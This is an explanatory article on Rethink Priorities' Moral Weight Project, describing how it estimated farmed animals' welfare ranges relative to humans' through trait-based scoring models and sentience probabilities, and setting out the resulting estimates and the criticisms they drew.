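# Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project: how it estimates animals' welfare ranges, and what it found

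## What is a welfare range, and why did the project measure it?

The Moral Weight Project was a research project in animal ethics and comparative psychology that ran from May 2021 to February 2023 at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charitable funders. The philosopher Bob Fischer of Texas State University led it. He and his colleagues estimated how intense the pleasures and pains of eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, can be relative to a human's. They did so because funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good it can with the money it has, must choose between causes such as antimalarial bed nets for children and campaigns to get laying hens out of cages.

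For work that helps people, many of these funders already share a unit, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. Averting one DALY means preventing the loss of one year of healthy human life. There is no similar unit for animals. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that came out of the project, points out that welfare scientists' tools compare animals within a species, not across species. They can be used to judge, for example, whether hens fare better in one housing system than in another. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* attributes the difficulty to underdetermination. Two animals may differ on a measured indicator because their feelings differ, or because the indicator relates to feelings differently in each animal, and the data fit both explanations.

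Scoring animals directly on the DALY scale assumes that an injury is as bad for an animal as a comparable injury is for a human, which is the point in dispute. Fischer (2023) illustrates this with broken bones in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*. A broken femur in a human scores about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is worst. Most hens in conventional cages have fractures of the keel, or breastbone. If a broken keel also scores 0.3, a hen's year in a cage is as bad as the loss of roughly four months of healthy human life. Assumptions like this can affect how funders spend a great deal of money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, once estimated that corporate campaigns for hens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a year of chicken life counts as much as a year of human life.

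Fischer said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that, before the project, funders either split their budgets without making the comparison or used a number based on neuron counts or their own hunches. Rethink Priorities published five preliminary reports on the subject in 2020. The project's results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum from October 2022, in a series that *The moral weight project sequence* (Fischer, 2022) introduced. Oxford University Press published the book in 2024.

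### Range, capacity and weight

An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. The project states it relative to a human's range, which it sets at 1. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that a pig's range might stretch from full health on a farm sanctuary to a botched slaughter. Only individuals have welfare ranges, so "the range of a hen" is shorthand for the average among hens.

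Capacity for welfare is the welfare range multiplied by lifespan. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. If an animal has a range of 0.5 and lives 10 years, its capacity is 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who has a range of 1 and lives 80 years. However, Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* notes that some brains perform more basic operations per second than others. If a faster brain fits more experience into a year, calendar years are an imperfect measure of lifespan for this purpose.

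The project measured welfare ranges because funders usually compare benefits over a fixed period, such as a year of better conditions for hens and a year of healthy life for a person. Differences in lifespan don't affect that comparison, so only the range counts. Lifespan would matter for comparing the creation of a whole chicken life with the creation of a whole human life, but funders seldom do that.

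The project defines the "best" human state as the average welfare of the average human in full health, which is well below the joy of holding one's newborn child. Rethink Priorities chose this level because a DALY represents a year of ordinary healthy life, so welfare converts directly to DALYs. The project also assumes that the worst state is as far below the neutral point, the level that is neither good nor bad for the individual, as the best state is above it. This implies that the worst human state is only as bad as ordinary healthy life is good, which is hard to believe of torture.

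A moral weight is the factor that converts a benefit to an animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. A hen's moral weight might be low because hens feel little, or because their feelings, however strong, count for less. In an earlier report, Rethink Priorities described the first as a difference in capacity for welfare and the second as a difference in moral status, the degree to which an animal's welfare matters.

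The project joined them through a chain of assumptions. The first was utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximise welfare. On this view, a benefit to a hen and a benefit to a human are equivalent when they are equally valuable. The second was unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Moral status then makes no difference, and an animal's moral weight depends only on its capacity for welfare, which is how much welfare it can have. The third was hedonism, the view that an individual's welfare consists wholly of its valenced experiences, the ones that feel good or bad. The two ends of an animal's welfare range are therefore the most intense pleasure and the most intense pain it can feel. Together, these assumptions turn the moral question into one about the intensity of feeling, which evidence about animals' traits can inform.

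A reader who accepts only the early steps of this argument can still use the numbers. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that they estimate how well and how badly an animal's life can go relative to a human's and, under hedonism, how intense its valenced experiences can be. They can be treated as moral weights only if the reader also accepts the later steps.

### From a welfare range to DALYs

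Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with made-up figures. In its example, the human range runs from −50 to 50, and a hen's range is 10% of that, from −5 to 5. Over a year, the hen's welfare averages −2.5 in a conventional cage, halfway down the negative half of her range, and −1.25 in a cage-free system, a quarter of the way down. The move therefore gains her 1.25 units. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 units, the positive half of the human range. Dividing 1.25 by 50 gives 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, so moving forty hens for a year does as much good as adding one year of healthy human life.

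The project set out to estimate only one of these inputs, the 10%. Someone else has to judge how far down her range a caged hen is, which requires deciding where her neutral point lies. Rethink Priorities expects such judgements to be controversial but thinks rough ones are good enough for most purposes.

The example also assumes symmetry around the neutral point. Suppose instead that a hen's range runs from −9 to 1, so she can suffer far more than she can flourish. Her range is still 10 units wide, or 10% of a human's. But a quarter of the negative part is now 2.25 units, so the same reform averts 2.25 / 50 = 0.045 DALYs.

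The results also depend on whether the human range is symmetrical or wholly positive. The DALY scale has no states worse than death, which amounts to treating the human range as wholly positive, from 0 to 100. A healthy year is then worth 100 units, which halves every result. Both the project's introduction and Fischer's 2023 article acknowledge this convention, and both give 0.0125 for the hen with the symmetrical range.

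| Human range | Hen's range | Gain from the reform | DALYs averted per hen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| −50 to 50 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.045 |
| 0 to 100 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.0225 |

So the value of the reform varies by a factor of 3.6 even with the same welfare range. Fischer assumed symmetry for simplicity. He finds it plausible that animals can fare badly to a greater degree than they can fare well. If so, he notes, the assumption works against animals, and people who think animals matter little have hardly any reason to object to it.

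It can also mislead when the choice is between two species. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post asked what happens if one species' range lies mostly above the neutral point and another's mostly below it. Fischer gave an example from animal research. If both ranges are symmetrical and a fruit fly's is smaller than a pig's, it is better to do something terrible to the fly. If the ranges are lopsided, replacing the animal that has the larger range with the one that has the smaller could make matters worse. Fischer agreed that the neutral point is important and very hard to locate.

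The project separately assumes that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts, an assumption it calls valence symmetry. This could be true even if no hen ever felt a pleasure as intense as her worst pain.

### How much depends on hedonism?

Fischer assumed hedonism partly to finish the work in the time available and partly because he thinks the arguments for it are strong. Animal welfare science has also been moving towards some form of it. The choice has large effects because under hedonism only the intensity of feelings counts, not their variety. Humans have a far greater variety of feelings than chickens do, including heartbreak and disappointment when their team loses, so much of what seems to set human lives apart is left out of the comparison. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that results favourable to animals are not in themselves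 a reason to reject hedonism. Someone who rejects it on other grounds will still want to know how far the animal figures would fall without it.

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that switching from hedonism to an objective list theory would lower animals' welfare ranges relative to humans' by about two thirds, and in any case by less than a factor of ten. On an objective list theory, pleasure is one good among several, and friendship, knowledge, autonomy and meaningful work are good for a person whether or not they bring any pleasure. If most animals can have few of these other goods, including them widens the human range and leaves the animals' ranges about the same.

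To estimate how much non-hedonic goods could widen a welfare range, Fischer imagines Tortured Tim, who is in extraordinary physical agony but has friends, love and knowledge. Suppose the hedonic part of Tim's range runs from −50 to 50, and his agony puts him at −50. Fischer finds it highly implausible that Tim's other goods lift him above zero. If they did, it would be rational for Tim, thinking only of himself, to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner. So these goods add at most 50 units, and Tim's total range is at most 1.5 times its hedonic part.

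Torture may also destroy some goods, such as autonomy. If it destroys half of them, the complete set could add up to 100 units, which doubles the human welfare range. If non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, mirror the goods, they add another 100 units and the range triples. If a hen has a tenth of a human's hedonic range and gains nothing from these non-hedonic goods and bads, her welfare range falls from 0.1 to about 0.03 of a human's. To be cautious, Fischer allows for a tenfold reduction.

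The threefold figure depends on the guess that torture spares half of Tim's goods. If torture destroyed nine tenths of them instead, the same steps would allow 500 units of goods and 500 of bads on top of the original 100, making the range eleven times its hedonic part. The argument therefore doesn't prove the ceiling of ten, which is a judgement about how much of a good life survives agony.

Readers challenged this point in the comments on the Rethink Priorities post. One of them, Larks, imagined a Tim with a better life. This Tim is in agony from frostbite on a polar expedition, but he is among his oldest friends, is keeping a promise to his grandfather, and talks every day to the woman he will marry. Larks found it plausible that this Tim is comfortably well off on balance. He added that if pain stops Tim from attending to the good things in his life, we can't use the case to judge how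 large those goods are. Fischer replied that his own sense that Tim's life is good fades as he imagines the hypothermia setting in, and that if Tim is only just above zero, the multiplier is still under ten. He also reported that committed objective list theorists accept that a life can be worth living even under torture. He suspects they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it, but he conceded that the thought experiment won't produce agreement.

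Another commenter, Leonard, gave an example about pleasure. Sarah can either enter an experience machine that will give her perfect bliss or keep a moderately good life in the real world. Many people think she would be better off staying out. If a few ordinary non-hedonic goods outweigh the best possible experiences, those goods seem to be worth far more than Fischer allows.

Fischer replied that refusing the machine is consistent with the threefold estimate. Suppose Sarah's hedonic scale runs from −100 to 100 and her total scale from −300 to 300. The machine would give her 100 units of pleasure. Outside it, she might have 25 units of pleasure and 100 of the 200 available units of non-hedonic good, for a total of 125, so she is right to refuse.

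Leonard replied that this depends entirely on the word "half". Suppose an ordinary life contains 10 units of pleasure and only a tenth of the possible non-hedonic goods. For Sarah to be right, the full set must be worth more than 900 units, which makes her range over ten times its hedonic part. Neither of them could determine which fraction is correct. Leonard granted that the objection may matter less for decisions about farmed animals, since these mostly concern suffering, and few people think that other goods can outweigh the worst suffering.

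Joel, commenting on the main Rethink Priorities post, objected more broadly. He values life itself, freedom, achievement and love apart from the happiness they bring. If these goods matter enough, and most animals cannot have them, the results are not robust to a change of theory. Fischer asked him how much larger these goods make the human range, and said that even if they made it a hundred times larger, campaigns for hens would still look very good in many cost-effectiveness calculations. For example, Open Philanthropy's old figure of 10,000 would still be 100 after dividing by 100. This reply defends a ranking of charities but does not answer Joel's point about the ranges, since a hundredfold difference would put a hen's welfare range far below anything that the Tortured Tim argument allows.

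### If some welfare counts for more

Hierarchicalism, a rival to unitarianism, is the view that some individuals' welfare, or some kinds of welfare, matters more than an equal amount of other welfare. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Rethink Priorities grants that anyone who holds this view may reasonably discount the project's estimates by some factor, but would still need those estimates as a baseline. Fischer thinks hierarchicalism is very hard to defend.

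Fischer's main objection to hierarchicalism in the 2023 article is that it double counts. Suppose a hierarchicalist says that human welfare matters more because humans can reason and plan. Those abilities may well give humans more welfare to lose, but the welfare range already includes that difference. The hierarchicalist needs a further reason why the same abilities should also make each unit of welfare weigh more.

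Hierarchicalism also has a problem with species boundaries. People drawn to it usually want all humans to rank above all chickens, and chickens above carp. But whatever trait they base the ranking on, some members of the higher group will lack it and some members of the lower group will have it. They must either rank some members of the lower group above some members of the higher one, which most people find unacceptable, or rank by species alone, which is arbitrary.

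Finally, Fischer doubts that hierarchicalism would change much in practice. He proposes setting the discount for a trait by finding humans whose welfare it would also discount, or cats and dogs if there are none, and asking how steep a discount still seems right. He expects the answers to be modest, but he offers no survey to support this prediction about people's intuitions. The argument also applies only to hierarchies based on traits. Someone who holds that being human matters in itself can discount a hen's welfare as steeply as they like, and Fischer's objection to this view is that it is speciesist.

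## How does evidence about animals' traits become a number?

No instrument can measure the intensity of a hen's pain, so the project relied on proxies, observable traits that may indicate the size of an animal's welfare range. To choose them, Fischer's team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. One theory is that they represent how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. Another is that they provide a common currency for decisions, letting an animal weigh food against danger. A third is that they help animals learn, because an animal repeats what felt good and avoids what felt bad.

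Rethink Priorities thinks all of these functions may be linked to three broad capacities: the complexity of an animal's concepts and representations, the complexity of its decisions, and the richness of its emotions. The team therefore looked for traits that indicate these capacities, such as memory and mental time travel for representation, inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a tempting response) for decisions, and boredom, curiosity and frustration for emotional richness. The *Moral Weight Explainer*, a guide to the project's methods, sorts the full list of traits into seven groups, which also cover learning, responses to pain and painkillers, social behaviour such as mourning, and features of the brain.

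### The Welfare Range Table

Eleven people reviewed the scientific literature on more than 90 of these traits in the eleven farmed species. They included philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers and a veterinarian. For each pairing of a species and a trait, they searched Google Scholar, then the references in recent reviews, then Web of Science. If nobody had studied the trait in that species, they looked for studies of its family, then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing but often spent two or three.

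The team graded each pairing of animal and trait "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no" or "likely no", and used "unknown" when it found no literature that bore fairly directly on the pairing. The grades express how likely the animal is to have the trait to any degree. To check consistency, the team compared grades across species. It had at first given honey bees a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C) and pigs a "lean no". Researchers had held pigs to a higher standard, so the team changed the pigs' grade to "lean yes". Reviewers who had not worked on a species then rechecked 15% of its traits. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes" but never changed a positive grade to a negative one or the reverse.

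The resulting table has many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, and very few negative grades. Rethink Priorities says negatives are rare partly because positive results are easier to publish, so scientists tend to test animals for traits they expect to find. The unknowns also depend on how widely the reviewers searched. For example, Sebastien, a French science writer, commented that trace conditioning, in which an animal links two events separated by a gap, had been shown in trout, a close relative of salmon.

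### From grades to points

Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how the team turned the grades into scores. For each trait, a computer program draws a random probability from the grade's range. If pigs have a "likely yes" for avoiding a food that once made them ill, the program draws a number between 0.75 and 1, say 0.9, and then gives the pig that trait with that probability. Each trait the pig has in that run earns one point, or five if the team was highly confident that the trait matters for welfare ranges. The program repeats this 10,000 times for each species.

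| Grade | Probability that the program draws | Average score for an ordinary trait |
|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 |
| Lean yes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Lean no | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Likely no | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

The team assumed that humans have every trait on the list, so humans receive every trait in every run and no other animal can score higher. An animal with a "likely yes" for every trait would average 0.875 of the human score.

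The simulation gives an "unknown" trait a probability of zero, although "unknown" stood for a credence of 50% in the literature review. As a result, a trait that an animal probably lacks adds more to its score, on average, than a trait nobody has studied. If someone tested salmon for an unstudied trait and found weak evidence against it, the salmon's average score for that trait would rise from 0 to 0.375. Duffy acknowledges that scoring unknowns as zero probably leads to underestimates for several species.

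The program also draws each trait independently, though many traits probably occur together. Across dozens of independent draws, high and low ones largely cancel out, so the totals stay close to their average. If an animal that has one trait tends to have several related ones, its true total could be much further from that average, so the simulation probably understates the uncertainty within each model.

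### Eight ways to score an animal

Suppose the list has 50 traits and the team is highly confident about 10 of them. A human scores 40 + 10 × 5 = 90 points. In one run, an invented animal has 20 of the ordinary traits and 6 of the high-confidence ones, so it scores 20 + 6 × 5 = 50 points. The welfare range this implies depends on which of the project's eight models is used, because they differ in the traits they count and in what they do with the total. In the table, A stands for the animal's points and H for the human's.

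| Model | How it scores an animal |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | A ÷ H, counting all traits |
| Qualitative minus social | A ÷ H, leaving out social traits |
| High-confidence (simple scoring) | A ÷ H, counting only high-confidence traits |
| Cubic | (A ÷ H)³, counting all traits |
| Higher-confidence proxies (cubic) | (A ÷ H)³, counting only high-confidence traits |
| Pleasure-and-pain-centric | Emphasises hedonic traits, such as emotions and responses to pain |
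| Higher-lower pleasures | Sets cognitive traits against hedonic ones, so that more cognition means a wider range |
| Undiluted experience | The animal's hedonic points ÷ its cognitive points, divided by the same ratio for humans |

On the qualitative model, the invented animal's welfare range is 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56 of a human's. On the cubic model, it is 0.56 cubed, or 0.17. Cubing hardly changes the welfare range of an animal close to the human total, but it reduces that of an animal with half the human total to an eighth of a human's. If only the high-confidence traits count, the invented animal has 6 out of 10, which gives 0.6 on the qualitative model and 0.22 on the cubic model.

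The higher-lower pleasures model draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. On this model, an animal with greater cognitive abilities can have more welfare. The undiluted experience model instead assumes that understanding makes feelings less intense. For example, a dog that watches its owner pack a suitcase cannot reason that she will be back on Sunday, so it may feel more intense distress than a person would.

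An animal can score above 1 on this model. Suppose 45 of a human's 90 points are hedonic and 45 are cognitive, while 30 of the invented animal's 50 points are hedonic and 20 are cognitive. The animal's ratio of hedonic to cognitive points is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 and the human's is 1, so the animal's welfare range is 1.5 times a human's. If the animal had only 10 cognitive points, its range would be three times a human's. Scoring unknown traits as zero is cautious on most of the models, but here it can widen an animal's range, because an animal whose cognition nobody has studied gets fewer cognitive points.

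The team left out four of the other models it had built. The Equality Model gives every species the same range, and Fischer thought critics could accuse it of unfairly favouring animals. The Quantitative Model used measured quantities instead of yes-or-no traits. Fischer had commissioned research for it, but the data were so sparse that the team had to fill many gaps semi-arbitrarily. The Grouped Proxy Model and the JND Model (short for "just noticeable difference", the smallest change a subject can detect) needed assumptions beyond the project's main ones. The reason for dropping the Equality Model is the weakest of these, because it concerns how the model would look to critics rather than whether it is likely to be true.

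### Adjusting for the speed of experience

The flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Some animals see flicker at rates where humans see a steady light, which might mean that they have more moments of experience per second. Jason Schukraft, who had studied the question for Rethink Priorities, estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in the rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks this rate. Multiplying the two gives 28%.

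The adjustment weights the possible effect by that chance. With a probability of 0.28, an animal's range should be multiplied by r, the ratio of its flicker-fusion frequency to a human's, and with a probability of 0.72 it should stay as it is:

adjusted range = range × (0.72 + 0.28 × r)

If r is 1.5 for the invented animal, the multiplier is 0.72 + 0.42 = 1.14. This raises the animal's welfare range from 0.56 to 0.63 on the qualitative model and from 0.17 to about 0.20 on the cubic model.

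This adjustment fits awkwardly with the idea of a welfare range, which concerns welfare at a single time, because experiencing more moments per second does not make any one moment more intense. The adjusted figure is closer to an estimate of how much welfare an animal can have per second. That makes it useful for comparing a year of relief for a hen with a year of health for a person, but it no longer describes only the intensity of feelings.

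### The probability of sentience

The figures so far assume that the animal is sentient. To estimate the probability that it is, Duffy's team began with judgements that Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford published in 2019, and gave the three equal weight. The team then updated these probabilities with a separate list of behavioural evidence, using the same grades and kind of simulation.

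Some of the behaviour on that list can occur without consciousness. People show classical conditioning to things they are unaware of, for instance, so finding it in a fly is weak evidence that the fly feels anything. The team therefore scored unconscious human processes on the same list and compared each animal with them. The starting probability is multiplied by the fourth root of the ratio between the two scores:

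updated probability = starting probability × (animal's score ÷ score of unconscious human processes)^¼

An animal with the same score as unconscious human processes keeps its starting probability. For an animal that scores twice as high, a starting probability of 0.6 rises to 0.71. Duffy says the exponent of ¼ is somewhat arbitrary, and that ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified. With ½, the same evidence would raise 0.6 to 0.85, and with ⅙, to 0.67. The procedure resembles Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, but doesn't apply it, because nobody knows how likely a sentient fish or fly is to show a given number of these behaviours.

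Because the exponent reduces the effect of the evidence, the final probabilities depend mostly on the starting ones, some of which were taken from other animals. The 2019 judgements didn't cover five of the species, so pigs received the starting probabilities for cows, silkworms those for earthworms, black soldier flies those for fruit flies, and salmon and carp those for crabs. The median for salmon therefore started at 0.31, and the evidence raised it only to 0.33. If salmon had started with the chickens' median of 0.82, the same proportional update would have raised it to about 0.86, and their sentience-adjusted range would be more than two and a half times as large. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post suggested that using the crabs' probabilities had biased the results against fish.

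If the invented animal has a 0.8 probability of being sentient, its welfare range falls from 0.63 to 0.51 on the qualitative model and from 0.20 to 0.16 on the cubic model.

### Combining the models

The last step is a mixture model. The program picks one of the eight models at random, with equal probability, draws a welfare range from that model's results for the species, and repeats this 10,000 times. A second version adds a ninth model based only on neuron counts and weights all nine equally. The project reported the medians of these draws. If the project had used only the qualitative and cubic models, about half the draws for the invented animal would be near 0.51 and half near 0.16, and the median could fall between them, at a figure that neither model supports.

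The mixture weights its eight models equally, but five of them use either a plain total of traits or the cube of that total, and the traits they count overlap heavily. The mixture therefore gives five eighths of its weight to the idea that an animal's welfare range grows with the number of human traits it has. A different set of eight equally weighted models could have given a different answer.

The mixture can also give misleading results when someone compares two species. A commenter on the same post asked whether the team thought one model was right for every species or different models might be right for different ones. If one model is right for all, an analyst studying whether replacing chicken with pork reduces suffering should use the same model for both animals in each run. Drawing the two welfare ranges separately would overstate the uncertainty about the difference between them.

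### Do more traits mean stronger feelings?

The weakest step in the calculation converts a score of 50 points out of 90 into a feeling 0.56 times as intense. This assumes that intensity rises in proportion to the number of traits, or to the cube of that number, and theories of what feelings are for don't imply either. For example, if pain gives an animal a common scale for comparing options, a burn must feel worse than a scratch, but it could be either agonising or merely unpleasant.

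There is little evidence on how animals' traits relate to the intensity of their experiences. In an earlier report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft concluded that some aspects of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one. He also found no good objective measure of intensity. Emotional complexity seemed to go with a wider range in general, but this depends on how feelings combine. If shame adds to the badness of pain, an animal that can feel both can feel worse than one that can feel only pain. But the capacity for shame doesn't make an animal's worst state any worse if extreme pain takes up all of its attention. Fischer's team doubted that feelings add up in this way but wasn't certain, so it included emotional traits.

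*A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a journal article that sets out the general method, distinguishes how strong a stimulus must be to produce a given response from how strong an animal's response can be. Animals may differ in both, but only the second affects a welfare range. This distinction is especially relevant to the pain traits. For example, heightened sensitivity after an injury, which is on the project's list, shows that an animal's pain threshold can change, but it is less clear whether it shows anything about the animal's worst pain.

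The article also proposes that a panel of experts weight the traits through structured rounds of discussion, known as the Delphi method. The simulation used only two weights, one and five. Better weights could change the results considerably, for example if we discovered, in Fischer's hypothetical, that a self-concept matters ten times as much as parental care. But a panel could not check its weights against known welfare ranges, because there are none. Rethink Priorities says this is why it keeps doubtful traits on the list, since each has some support from a version of hedonism or a theory of valenced experience.

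James Brobin's *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026) criticises a later version of the method, which uses 48 behavioural traits, but his objections also apply to this version. He argues that a list of 5,000 traits would probably produce very different results, because cognitively sophisticated animals are likely to have many more of the narrow abilities on such a list. He also points out that applying a logarithm or an exponential would change the estimates enormously, and that one could easily argue for either.

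The choice of formula limits how small an estimate can be. On the qualitative model, a single ordinary trait gives the invented animal 1 ÷ 90, or about 0.01 of a human's range, so an animal with even a few traits cannot score as low as a thousandth, however faint its feelings are. On the cubic model, an animal with 9 of the 90 points scores a thousandth. The data on traits are the same in both cases and give no reason to choose one formula over the other.

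Fischer accepted Brobin's criticisms and called the models "toy models" that no one should trust in isolation. He said they make sense only alongside a more general argument that, under hedonism, differences between species are likely to be small, and anyone who proposes a large difference has to justify it. This position is coherent, but it means that much of the case for fairly high numbers depends on who bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a bee's pain could as easily be a thousandth as a tenth as intense as a human's would find little in the trait counts to change their mind.

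### Traits that come in degrees, and missing negatives

The yes-or-no scoring also ignores how much of a trait an animal has. One example is reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. Some animals learn to switch in far fewer trials than others, but they all get the same score. Brobin notes that shrimp and bonobos can both count as social, though bonobos probably have much more complex social lives.

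Rethink Priorities concedes the point but doubts that better scoring is possible yet. For reversal learning, researchers could at least count trials. Parental care obviously differs between humans and chickens, but Fischer saw no way to quantify the difference without controversial assumptions that would probably favour humans. Scoring traits by degree could have a large effect. If the invented animal had each of its traits to half the human degree, its score would fall from 50 points to 25, and its range before the other adjustments would fall from 0.56 to 0.28 on the qualitative model and from 0.17 to 0.02 on the cubic one. Fischer replied to Brobin that another correction would have the opposite effect, because more research on neglected species such as fish and flies would raise their scores. He said the net effect of the two corrections was an open question.

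A related worry is that the estimates may be too high, because the review recorded very few absences even though most animals probably lack many of the traits. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and accepts that discounting the estimates by 25% to 50% might make sense, but rejects a discount of 90% or more. It argues that scientists have often been surprised by what animals can do, so at least some of the traits listed as unknown should turn out to be present.

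Under Duffy's scoring, though, most of the missing negative results can't have inflated the totals, because unknown traits already count as zero. Recording those traits as absent would, if anything, add a fraction of a point. The objection matters mainly if some positive grades are mistaken, for example because journals publish studies that find an ability but not studies that fail to find it. If a quarter of an animal's points came from such mistakes, its welfare range would fall by 25% on the qualitative model, which is within the discount that Rethink Priorities allows, and by 58% on the cubic model.

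## What estimates came out, and how did the book change them?

Rethink Priorities published its estimates for the eleven species in January 2023. The estimates come from the nine-model mixture that includes neuron counts, and they are adjusted for the speed of experience and the probability of sentience.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
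| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure of 0.332 for chickens compares how intensely chickens and humans can feel at a given time. It leaves out how long they live and how well they actually fare, so it does not mean that one person is worth three chickens. A commenter called Sabs asked whether a person is then worth around 50 chickens. Lifespans of 80 years for a person and about five for a chicken would give roughly that number, since 80 ÷ (5 × 0.332) is 48. Fischer agreed, but only if Sabs measures a person's value purely by the welfare that person can generate, measures welfare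 by the intensity of pleasures and pains, treats the two symmetrically and ignores indirect effects.

Another commenter, Emre, added that a chicken might have a wide range mainly because it can feel excruciating pain, even if its best life is not very good. Fischer confirmed that the estimates concern how much value an individual could add to the world, not how much the average individual adds.

### How likely is each animal to be sentient?

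Each figure in the table combines how intensely an animal can feel with how likely it is to feel anything at all. Including that likelihood changes little for pigs, which the project estimates are almost certainly sentient, but it changes the shrimp figure a lot, so the shrimp median of 0.031 does not mean that a sentient shrimp's pain is 3% as intense as a human's. Duffy estimated the probability of sentience for eighteen kinds of animal, some of them wild.

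| Animal | Mean | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.925 | 0.973 | 0.737 to 0.99 |
| Cows | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.712 to 0.99 |
| Chickens | 0.876 | 0.904 | 0.629 to 0.99 |
| Octopuses | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.439 to 0.99 |
| Bees | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.038 to 0.905 |
| Fruit flies | 0.451 | 0.329 | 0.067 to 0.919 |
| Carp | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.081 to 0.912 |
| Crayfish | 0.453 | 0.327 | 0.082 to 0.910 |
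| Salmon | 0.451 | 0.327 | 0.078 to 0.909 |
| Crabs | 0.426 | 0.308 | 0.078 to 0.850 |
| Ants | 0.300 | 0.234 | 0.032 to 0.580 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.294 | 0.218 | 0.079 to 0.574 |
| Spiders | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.016 to 0.521 |
| Cockroaches | 0.265 | 0.184 | 0.018 to 0.570 |
| Earthworms | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.002 to 0.244 |
| Sea hares | 0.128 | 0.040 | 0.002 to 0.384 |
| Silkworms | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.002 to 0.239 |
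| *C. elegans* (a nematode worm) | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.268 |

The team did not study sentience in shrimp, so it used its starting probabilities for crabs, which have a median of 0.31. Many of the intervals are wide because the three people who supplied the starting judgements disagreed, and their combined distribution has three peaks.

Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability of sentience below 0.3 for pigs, chickens, carp or salmon, or below 0.01 for the invertebrates. Yet in one run out of twenty, the simulation gives salmon a probability under 0.08. If the floor of 0.3 is right, the figures for fish should be somewhat higher than those in the table.

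The choice between means and medians also matters. The project multiplied each welfare range by the animal's probability of sentience. A commenter suggested instead setting the range to zero whenever the animal is not sentient, which would leave the means unchanged. But eight of the eleven species have a mean probability of sentience below one half, so their medians would fall to zero. Another commenter asked why the post gave medians at all, since people who compare charities normally care about expected values. For shrimp, the mean in Duffy's technical document is 0.19, about six times the median.

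### Why are the intervals so wide?

The interval for pigs runs from 0.005 to 1.031. One commenter, Henry, said he could draw no conclusion from it, because the low end would justify making the cages even smaller and the high end would justify pushing his grandmother down the stairs to save a pig.

The low end comes from the neuron-count model, which always puts pigs at 0.005, the number of neurons in a pig's brain divided by the number in a human's. One draw in nine, or about 11%, uses this model, so the 5th percentile falls among these draws. For carp the ratio is 0.00016, which appears as 0 in the table.

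When Duffy left neuron counts out, the 5th percentile rose to 0.199 for pigs and 0.086 for chickens. The medians changed much less, rising from 0.512 to 0.565 for pigs and from 0.327 to 0.368 for chickens. (The medians in the technical document differ slightly from those in the January post.) Fischer's team is sceptical of neuron counts and describes the weight it gave them as a compromise with the views of others in the effective altruism community.

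The high end of the estimates comes mostly from the undiluted experience model, which assumes that less cognition means more intense feeling. It was the only model with a long tail of high values. It probably also explains why shrimp have a higher 95th percentile than pigs, although the pigs' median is about seventeen times as large. Scientists have studied shrimp cognition very little, which widens the shrimp's range under this model.

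Henry's two extremes therefore come from two particular theories, and a reader who rejects both can use a narrower interval. But as Duffy notes, the intervals don't account for doubts about the project's method. They would be wider if they included doubts about whether counting traits can measure intensity at all.

### Why do bees rank above salmon?

The median welfare range is 0.071 for bees and 0.056 for salmon. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but it kept this order because it worried about a bias in favour of vertebrates, found bees impressive, and knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. The two intervals also overlap almost entirely.

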